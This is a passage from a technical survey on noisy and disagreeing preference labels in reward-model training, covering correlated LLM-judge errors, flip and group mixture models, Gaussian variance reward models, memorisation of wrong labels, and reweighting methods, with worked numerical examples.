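The clearest measurements come from language models used as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine on 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would predict fewer than one. A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18. More judges of the same kind could never raise the figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The shared errors also had a direction. Reporting "contradiction" too readily accounted for 51% of the mistakes on the items that all nine got wrong, although only 16.5% of all items had that label.

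*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points to the pretraining data, model families and post-training that such judges share. Human annotators don't share these, so the numbers may not apply to them. But they do share guidelines and, as the length example showed, tastes.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of judges. Let J_j be 1 if judge j votes for a label and 0 otherwise. The log-odds of that label are then

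b₀ + Σ a_j J_j + Σ b_jk J_j J_k,

where the last sum runs over pairs of judges. A negative b_jk discounts the agreement of two judges who tend to make the same mistakes. If the judges' dependence is the same under both labels, the pair terms cancel and the rule is again a weighted vote, with weights that allow for redundancy.

A rule that assumes judges err independently can provably keep getting a constant share of answers wrong however many judges vote, even if every judge is better than chance. In the example used for the proof, the judges sometimes all give the same wrong answer, and the rule treats their agreement as decisive. The paper that proves this also proposes a method, which did better than the classical ones on three real tasks (relevance, toxicity and summarisation) with six language models as judges.

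A term for every pair of judges is practical for six judges, but the 227 annotators of MultiPref would require 25,651 terms, and most pairs would have labelled few of the same items. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) needs fewer parameters because it gives each group of annotators a shared bias, which it estimates with an extended EM algorithm. *JABER* (2026) estimates jointly whether an existing label is correct and whether the annotators share a persistent bias.

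### A minority that looks like noise

All of these models assume that each item has one right answer, but a preference comparison may not have one. Suppose that 80% of annotators choose response A with probability 0.95, while the other 20% choose B with probability 0.95. A gets 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of the votes. Suppose instead that everyone prefers A with probability 0.95, and that random flips reverse 20% of the labels. The calculation is the same, so A again gets 77%. If the two groups hold opposite preferences on every pair, comparing vote shares across pairs can't distinguish their disagreement from random flips either.

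The flip mixture gives a vote for B a weight of 0.17 because it estimates an 83% chance that the vote was flipped. In the population with two groups, 83% is actually the chance that the vote came from a member of the minority. The flip mixture also fits a margin of 2.9, which corresponds to 95% of people choosing A. Plain Bradley–Terry fits a margin of 1.2, which matches the 77% who actually choose A.

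*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that no M-estimator, meaning a method that minimises an average loss over the data, can use anonymous labels to consistently estimate how much preferences vary between people. Data in which the same person labels two pairs are enough for a consistent estimate.

To see why, suppose each annotator labels two different pairs of the kind described above. The table gives the share of annotators with each combination of votes.

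| | Both with the majority | One each way | Both against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, no flips | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| One shared preference, 20% random flips | 59% | 35% | 5% |

A few hundred annotators would be enough to tell these apart. But the first row would also appear if everyone preferred A and 20% of annotators had misread the instructions and consistently picked the response they liked less. Crowd-BT fits the two-group data perfectly by giving every member of the minority a reliability of zero, which reverses their votes. Repeated labels can therefore show that a disagreement persists, but not that it is a mistake.

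### Mixtures over groups of annotators

A group mixture gives each hidden group of annotators its own reward model instead of giving each annotator a reliability. Group g contains a fraction π_g of the annotators, and its reward model gives each label a margin m_g. EM fits the mixture by repeating two steps.

1. For each annotator and each group, multiply π_g by σ(m_g) for every label the annotator gave. Rescale the results so that they sum to 1 over the groups.
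2. Train each group's reward model on all the labels, weighting each label by its annotator's probability of belonging to that group. Re-estimate the shares.

With the numbers above, an annotator who votes for B once has an 83% chance of belonging to the minority. A second vote for B, on another pair, raises this to 99%, while a vote for A on that pair returns it to 20%.

The flip mixture down-weights a dissenting label, whereas the group mixture assigns it to a different reward model. Each label's weights sum to 1 across the groups, so its total weight is never reduced. The group mixture therefore cannot account for real mistakes unless each group also has a flip rate. A model with both groups and flip rates would have the same two layers as the contaminated normal mixture.

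Groups of annotators can sometimes be found without knowing who gave which label. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) fits a mixture of two models to the pooled votes of two simulated annotators and recovers the preferences of each. The method worked on this toy problem because the assumed model of the annotators' behaviour was correct. The result is consistent with the example above, where the minority's preferences are the exact opposite of the majority's, because groups that differ in other ways can leave a pattern across many pairs that random flips would not.

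Someone still has to decide how to combine the groups' rewards. An average weighted by group size favours the majority again. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists several group-aware methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to raise the reward of the worst-served group. This protects a minority whose preferences really differ, but it would equally protect a group that had misread the instructions.

### Why annotators disagree, and what reward models learn from it

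How serious this problem is depends on how much of annotators' disagreement comes from error. Zhang and colleagues estimate that more than 75% of the disagreements they studied reflect individual preferences or unclear prompts. Length was the most common factor. Formatting contributed to 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, aesthetic taste to 14% and 22%, and technical complexity to 10% in each. In MultiPref, safety contributed to 16% of disagreements, and 20% were over which of two refusals was better.

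These percentages probably understate careless errors. The researchers read each pair looking for reasons people might disagree, and nearly any two responses differ in length or format, so they could have found a reason even if one annotator had clicked at random.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to answers that reflect no preference at all. An annotator who gives the last kind of answer is neither mistaken nor expressing a minority view, and might have chosen the opposite label on a different day.

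Reward models largely fail to distinguish split votes from clear ones. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings. The average difference between the two responses' scores was 1.57 where annotators agreed, 1.34 where they held strong preferences in both directions, and 0.86 where most of them saw a tie. Using small score differences to identify the divisive pairs gave an AUROC of 0.458, slightly worse than guessing, for a Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority votes, and 0.438 for one trained on every individual vote.

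On a divisive pair, a confident model therefore leads the flip mixture to discount the minority's labels as probable errors.

A language model used as a judge showed the same overconfidence. In MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73.8% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. A method that suppresses minority preferences could therefore still do well on benchmarks that use such judges.

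### Reliabilities and tie scores on MultiPref

MultiPref has four annotators per pair and identifies each of them, so it is a good dataset in which to look for minorities among annotators. Cao and colleagues used RE-PO to estimate the reliability of each of the dataset's 227 annotators. Most estimates were close to 1, but some were much lower. The low group appeared with both language models they trained and all four starting reliabilities, from 0.80 to 0.99, so it does not simply reflect the starting value. Cao and colleagues describe the annotators in this group as noisy.

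RE-PO's reliability estimates do not establish whether an annotator makes mistakes or has different preferences. They measure how well an annotator's labels agree with the model, which learns mostly from the majority. Suppose the majority chooses one response with probability 0.95 on every pair, and one careful annotator shares this preference on three quarters of the pairs but has the opposite one on the rest. The best-fitting reliability for this annotator is 0.75, the same as for someone who shares all the majority's preferences but misclicks a quarter of the time.

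The low reliability then reduces the weight of all the annotator's labels, even those on which their taste matches the majority's. Cao and colleagues could look for minorities by checking whether annotators with low reliabilities agree with one another. People who share a taste would agree, and so would people who share a misunderstanding, but people who click at random would not.

Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO's tied state on the same dataset, using a model they had trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives the average tied weight by how the human annotators voted.

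| Human votes | Pairs | Mean tied weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Divergent | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Mostly ties | 1,274 | 0.100 |

The means are in the expected order, and with thousands of pairs, chance is not a plausible explanation. But the differences are small, and even where most people saw a tie, the tied state got only a tenth of the weight. In the test with equally rated pairs from UltraFeedback, a similar difference in means corresponded to an AUROC of 0.62, so the tied weight would poorly predict whether people disagree about a particular pair.

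### Disagreement as variance

A reward model can also represent disagreement without identifying groups, by predicting how much people's rewards for a response vary. A Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An even split still means equal means, but a 60 to 40 split can now come from a small difference in means or from a large difference on which people vary a lot.

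Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on the full spread of annotators' answers, including ties and the strength of each preference. On MultiPref, it detected divisive pairs better than Bradley–Terry (an AUROC of 0.615 against 0.458) and predicted individual choices about equally well (66.4% against 66.3%).

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons alone cannot determine r and s. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every probability unchanged, as does adding a constant to all the means. They propose adding two anchor labels per response, which record whether its reward exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If the response passes them with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the normal curve (z = Φ⁻¹(q)), then

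s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

With thresholds of −1 and 1, for example, a response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 if 84% of people place it above the low threshold and 16% place it above the high one. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, so opinions of the response vary more.

In the experiments, though, Fang and colleagues produced the anchor labels by taking one score per response from a reward model or a language model, not from a range of people, and checking it against the two thresholds. These labels add a strong model's rating of the response's quality, which the competing methods did not receive, but they contain no information about how much people disagree, which still has to come from the split votes.

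The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B reward models trained on MultiPref. RewardBench and PPE-P are benchmarks for reward models, and PPE-P consists of human preferences.

| Method | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on majority votes | 75.9% | 57.1% |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| Gaussian, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% |

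Anchors improved the Gaussian model on both benchmarks, but on human preferences it remained slightly behind Bradley–Terry trained on vote shares. The anchored models came first on both HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. Without a comparison in which Bradley–Terry also learns from the anchor scores, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from modelling variance.

Someone who knows the variance must also decide how to use it. Fang and colleagues selected responses by a low quantile of the reward, r + Φ⁻¹(q)s, where r is the mean, s is the standard deviation and q is below one half. A separate reward model gave these responses better scores. At q = 0.1, this rule prefers a response with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 to one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. It rejects responses that some people strongly dislike, including some that others would have loved.

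### Unreliable or outvoted

Cao and colleagues assume that each pair has an underlying preference free of noise, and that an annotator who departs from it is less reliable. This assumption is reasonable when the question has a correct answer, such as which of two programs runs. It is also useful in practice, because ignoring reliability gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to separate error from legitimate disagreement by treating logical inconsistencies as errors and accepting differences of judgement that leave the core preference intact. This does not cover the hardest case, in which two consistent people prefer opposite responses.

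*Hidden Consensus* argues instead that disagreement can reflect ambiguity, interpretation or differences in values. It cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent sociodemographic groups, and work in social choice theory that treats how to combine preferences as a normative decision. On this view, reliability weighting is a voting rule that gives dissenters less than one vote each. It can be harsher on dissenters than a simple majority vote, because someone who often dissents also loses influence on pairs where opinion is evenly split.

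For general chat data, where much of the disagreement concerns length, format and taste, the objection seems more convincing than the assumption of a single right answer, but it is weaker for factual or technical prompts. Pairs with checkable answers could help show whether a particular annotator is careless or has unusual taste, because a careless annotator will also do badly on those pairs, while one with unusual taste in style need not. A developer could estimate reliability from the checkable pairs and use a group mixture for the rest, although this would miss a misreading that affects only questions of style.

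## When the model being trained judges its own labels

A label's posterior weight depends on its margin, and the margin comes from a model that is learning from that same label. This matters little in a small mixture model, because a group with one centre and one spread cannot fit every point closely, so an outlier usually stays far from the centre however long the algorithm runs. But a large network has enough parameters to fit each label separately, and once it has fitted a wrong label, the margin no longer shows that the label is wrong.

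### Memorised errors

Suppose a reward model has trained for so long that it gives every recorded label a probability of 0.999, including the wrong ones. With an estimated flip rate of 10%, each label then has a posterior weight of 0.9999. EM re-estimates the flip rate as the average of one minus the weight, so one full round takes the estimate from 10% to 0.01%. RE-PO moves only a tenth of the way after each batch, but it would still get below 0.1% in about 45 batches.

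The low estimate also removes the protection against labels that the model hasn't fitted yet. At a flip rate of 0.01%, a label is more likely flipped than correct only if its margin is below −9.2, so in practice the loss is Bradley–Terry again.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) trained 25 reward models on different splits of each dataset, with three passes over the data. The training loss dropped sharply after each pass, including in longer runs, which the paper takes as a sign that the models had memorised every pair, though a falling average could hide some pairs they had not memorised. The models did best on held-out pairs after a single pass, which is a good reason to train for only one.

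Stopping training early limits how much a model memorises individual labels, but it does not prevent the model from learning errors that follow a pattern. Pan and colleagues split the expected loss on a response into a part from the true label and a part from wrong labels. Where errors are likely, the part from wrong labels dominates the gradient, and training moves the model towards the wrong answer.

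Ordinary validation can miss this. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested their reward models on the original validation labels, on labels from GPT-4, and on the pairs where the two agreed. The ordinary model beat the denoised ones on the original labels, peaking at around 4,500 steps, but its accuracy fluctuated a lot on the other two sets. They conclude that its lead came from noise. If so, the errors in the training and validation labels must have shared some pattern, because memorising isolated flips cannot raise accuracy on new pairs.

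Accuracy can also fail to reveal random flips. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on them. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average margin, and swapping about 33% halved the larger model's, but accuracy did not fall in proportion. Smaller margins make flips harder to find. At a flip rate of 10%, a flipped label with a margin of −4 has a weight of 0.14, but if the margin shrinks to −2, the weight rises to 0.55. Both models used the ordinary loss. Margins should shrink less with a flip mixture whose flip rate is roughly right.

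### Early mistakes that last

The opposite failure begins when the model gets a kind of pair wrong early in training and then down-weights the labels that would have corrected it. For example, pairs where the better answer is a short admission of ignorance may be rare. Suppose all their labels are correct, but training on common pairs with similar features pushes their margin down with a constant force of 0.3 per label.

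Suppose a constant force of 0.3 pushes the margin down. Under Bradley–Terry, each label pulls the margin up with a force of 1 − p, which is greater than 0.3 whenever the margin is below 0.85, so the margin ends up at 0.85 wherever it starts. In a flip mixture with a flip rate of 10%, the pull is w − p, which peaks at a margin of −1.1 and is greater than 0.3 only between −2.8 and 0.6. A margin that starts at −2 therefore recovers to 0.6, while one that starts at −3 keeps falling, and the correct labels get less and less weight as it does. Any redescending method carries this risk, because its pull fades towards zero as the margin falls and becomes too weak to overcome a constant opposing force.

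The model is most likely to down-weight correct labels wrongly when they express rare judgements, because it has few other pairs from which to learn the same thing. It sees enough labels for common judgements to learn them before the weights have much effect.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) call this confirmation bias in *Two Minds Better Than One*. They recorded the loss of every pair in HH-RLHF over several passes, then trained separate reward models on the half with the lowest average loss and the half with the highest. They used each reward model to train a language model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a common baseline.

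| Pairs used for the reward model | Helpfulness: won / lost | Harmlessness: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Low-loss half | 40.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 17.7% |
| All pairs | 32.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 20.7% |
| High-loss half | 20.3% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 20.0% |

Dropping the high-loss half helped on both tests. But the language model still learned something about harmlessness from that half alone, which means many of its labels must have been right. The paper puts the noise in HH-RLHF at 20% to 30%. Even if every wrong label were in the high-loss half, 40% to 60% of the labels in that half would be correct.

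### Training before weighting

Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so one safeguard is a warm-up period before the weights take effect. In FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues use this period to train the flip-rate model on the language model's early predictions. The warm-up raised accuracy from 85.0 to 98.6 in one setting, as described earlier, and raised the win rate under all three training schedules they tried, by 6 to 30 points. Learning the flip rates early was probably unusually valuable here because the flips followed a rule based on a few features of the pair.

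PLC-DPO's warm-up lasts for the first 7% of training. When Cho and colleagues removed both the warm-up and the confidence-based mixing, the average win rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 59.0 to 48.9. The mixing probably accounts for most of that drop, because changing the length of the warm-up on Qwen2.5-7B had a smaller effect. There, PLC-DPO scored 57.9 with no warm-up, 58.3 with the default, 64.4 with a warm-up of 15% and 59.1 with one of 30%. However, the two tests used different models and benchmarks, and differences of a few points could be chance.

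Cho and colleagues also extended the warm-up to 30% on data with 20% of labels flipped. The average win rate rose from 71.0 to 73.6, but detection of the flipped labels hardly changed.

A warm-up helps little against an error the model learns early. A preference for long answers is simple and affects many pairs, so the model may well learn it before the warm-up ends. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: the margin can be misleading when the language model and its reference share systematic errors.

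### Two models that select data for each other

Collaborative Reward Modeling, the method that Zhang, Jing and colleagues propose, trains two reward models side by side.

1. Before each pass, sort all the pairs by one model's margins, from highest to lowest.
2. In each batch, have each model select the pairs with the lowest loss and leave out a fixed share. The share was 20% in most tests, and 30% when 40% of the labels were flipped.
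3. Train each model on the pairs that the other one selected.

If the two models make different mistakes, each can pass along correct labels that the other would have rejected. After training, the developer keeps the better model.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for Llama 3.2 3B models trained on HH-RLHF with random flips.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
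|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| One model that filters its own data | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| One model, sorted pairs, no filtering | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| Two models, unsorted pairs | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| Full method | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

The model that filtered its own data scored two to four points below the one that used sorted pairs without filtering. This is the most direct evidence that self-selection is harmful. Filtering with a second model instead added three to four points. But a second model is not enough by itself, since averaging two independently trained reward models scored only 68.8 with no added flips.

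Much of the improvement over standard training seems to come from the order of the pairs, since sorting without any filtering added about seven points at every flip rate. Sorting also weakens the filter. If the batches follow the sorted order, as they appear to in the printed algorithm, the last ones consist almost entirely of low-margin pairs, and each model still trains on 70% to 80% of them. The same rule discards at least a fifth of the easiest pairs.

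The detection results fit this reading. With 40% of labels flipped, Zhang, Jing and colleagues took the 40% of pairs with the highest loss and counted the flips among them. Flips made up 83% of these pairs for their method and 78% for a standard reward model, compared with 40% expected by chance. Out of every 100 pairs, their method found about 33 of the 40 flips and the standard model about 31. Finding two more flips per 100 pairs is unlikely to explain a ten-point gain on RewardBench.

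The two models also learn from the same labels, so they can share the same mistakes. Without sorting, the method is close to Co-Teaching, which failed in the experiments by Islam and colleagues when the wrong labels came from degraded images. Zhang, Jing and colleagues flipped labels only at random.

### Ensembles and held-out scores

Wang, Zheng and colleagues ranked the training pairs by their mean margin across ten reward models, split them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on validation pairs, and models trained on the next two were right about half the time. When the researchers reversed the labels in the two lowest tenths and trained again, accuracy improved.

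That result follows partly from the design. The lowest-ranked pairs are those whose labels contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, so a model trained only on them will learn the opposite pattern, whether or not the labels are wrong. Reversing the labels restores the majority pattern. Better evidence comes from GPT-4, which agreed with only 16% of the labels on the lowest-ranked held-out pairs.

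Denoising also seemed to help in reinforcement learning. Without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, training became unstable in its later stages with the ordinary reward model but not with the denoised ones. GPT-4 judged the resulting answers to be clearly less harmful, but the gain in helpfulness was smaller.

All ten models were trained on the same pairs, each in a different order. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of that order, but it cannot remove an error that all ten learned or reveal a flipped label that all ten memorised. Held-out scoring solves the memorisation problem. A developer could divide the data into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every pair has a score from a model that was not trained on its label. This takes five training runs. The GPT-4 comparison used held-out pairs and suggests that such scores are informative.

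Held-out scoring makes the problem worse for rare judgements. If a dataset contains only one pair of some kind, a model that has not seen that pair must score it using what it learned from other pairs. If the model gives the pair's label a margin of −3, the label gets a weight of 0.31 at a flip rate of 10%, whether or not it is correct. Holding out one part of the data also doesn't remove a bias that annotators share, because the other four parts contain it too.

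### Learning the weights

Meta-reweighting replaces the formula for the weight with a small network trained to choose weights that improve the main model on a separate test. That test usually needs clean labels. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, instead test whether a language model prefers the same response after they reword the prompt by translating it into Chinese and back.

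The small network takes a pair's margin and the sum of its two implicit rewards as input, and returns a weight between 0 and 1. Each round of training has four steps.

1. Weight a batch of pairs and make a trial update to the language model.
2. Record which response the trial model prefers in a second batch, keeping only the pairs where its probability for one response is at least 0.6.
3. Measure how well the trial model predicts those same preferences from the reworded prompts.
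4. Adjust the small network to favour pairs whose influence improves that prediction, then reweight the first batch and make the real update.

Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on two tasks with randomly flipped preference labels. GPT-5.1 then compared the model's answers with those of a DPO-trained model on 800 prompts. The win-score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a score of 1 means parity with DPO.

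| Task and flip rate | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped | Win-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 1.48 |
| Summarisation, 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1.53 |
| Summarisation, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 1.50 |
| Dialogue, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 1.45 |
| Dialogue, 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 1.61 |
| Dialogue, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

The win-scores are a poor measure of how well the weights separate flips from other labels. The highest score comes from a setting where the average weights of the two groups differ by 0.14, and the method still clearly beat DPO where they differed by 0.02. DPO gets worse as flips increase, which makes it easier to beat.

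A much simpler rule, which uses the model's probability p as the weight, scored as well as the learned weights in two of the six settings. In the other four, the learned weights scored 0.03 to 0.13 higher. Replacing the consistency test with clean labels improved the score in only one setting.

Consistency is weak protection against a shared bias. The rewording changes only the prompt, so a model that always prefers the longer response will always pass the test. Qu and colleagues prove that ideal weights can recover the clean solution, but their proof uses the true preferences in the outer test, whereas in practice the method uses the model's own predictions.

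*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies data weighting to reward models trained on human preferences and uses separate target datasets. A target dataset with trustworthy labels would provide a standard for the weights that doesn't come from the training data.

### How many flips the weights find

AUROC is the chance that a random flipped label scores higher than a random correct one, so it does not depend on how common flips are. When flips are rare, a filter can therefore have a good AUROC even though most of the labels it flags are correct.

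PLC-DPO's flipped weight had an AUROC of 0.73 with 20% random flips. We can estimate what a filter of that quality would do at a flip rate of 10%, using 1,000 pairs with 100 flips. We assume that the AUROC is still 0.73 and that the scores of flips and of correct labels are normally distributed with the same spread. Then AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so d = 0.87.

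| Threshold | Flips flagged | Correct labels flagged | Share of flagged labels that are flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 100 pairs | 29 | 71 | 29% |
| Catch half of the flips | 50 | 174 | 22% |
| Catch 80% of the flips | 80 | 441 | 15% |

Removing the 100 most suspicious pairs would lower the flip rate among the rest from 10% to 7.9%, but it would also discard 71 correct labels. Reversing those 100 labels instead would correct 29 and make 71 wrong, raising the total number of wrong labels from 100 to 142. Reversal helps only where a label is more likely wrong than right, which with these distributions is true of about three pairs in 1,000.

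PLC-DPO does not use a hard threshold. Its true separation may also be better than the AUROC of 0.73, because some of the pairs counted as correct must have had wrong labels to begin with. However, the flipped weight predicted disagreement with a separate reward model slightly better than it predicted wrong labels, with an AUROC of 0.78 on unaltered pairs, so it may measure departure from what reward models usually prefer as much as it measures error.

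The score can also rate correct labels as more suspect than flipped ones. In the test on hard pairs described earlier, the AUROC was still only 0.37 with 10% of labels flipped, so a filter would have removed correct labels at a higher rate than flipped ones.

Detection can work very well under favourable conditions. Luo and colleagues simulated 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons and flipped 5% or 10% of them, choosing only pairs with a clear preference, meaning a true margin of at least a set size. With a minimum of 1.5, their method flagged 70% of the flips and 1.2% of the correct labels. With a minimum of 4.5, it flagged 98% of the flips and 0.5% of the correct labels, and 94% of the flagged labels were flips. They had clean validation data for tuning, and their linear model had only 10 or 50 features, far too few to memorise thousands of labels.
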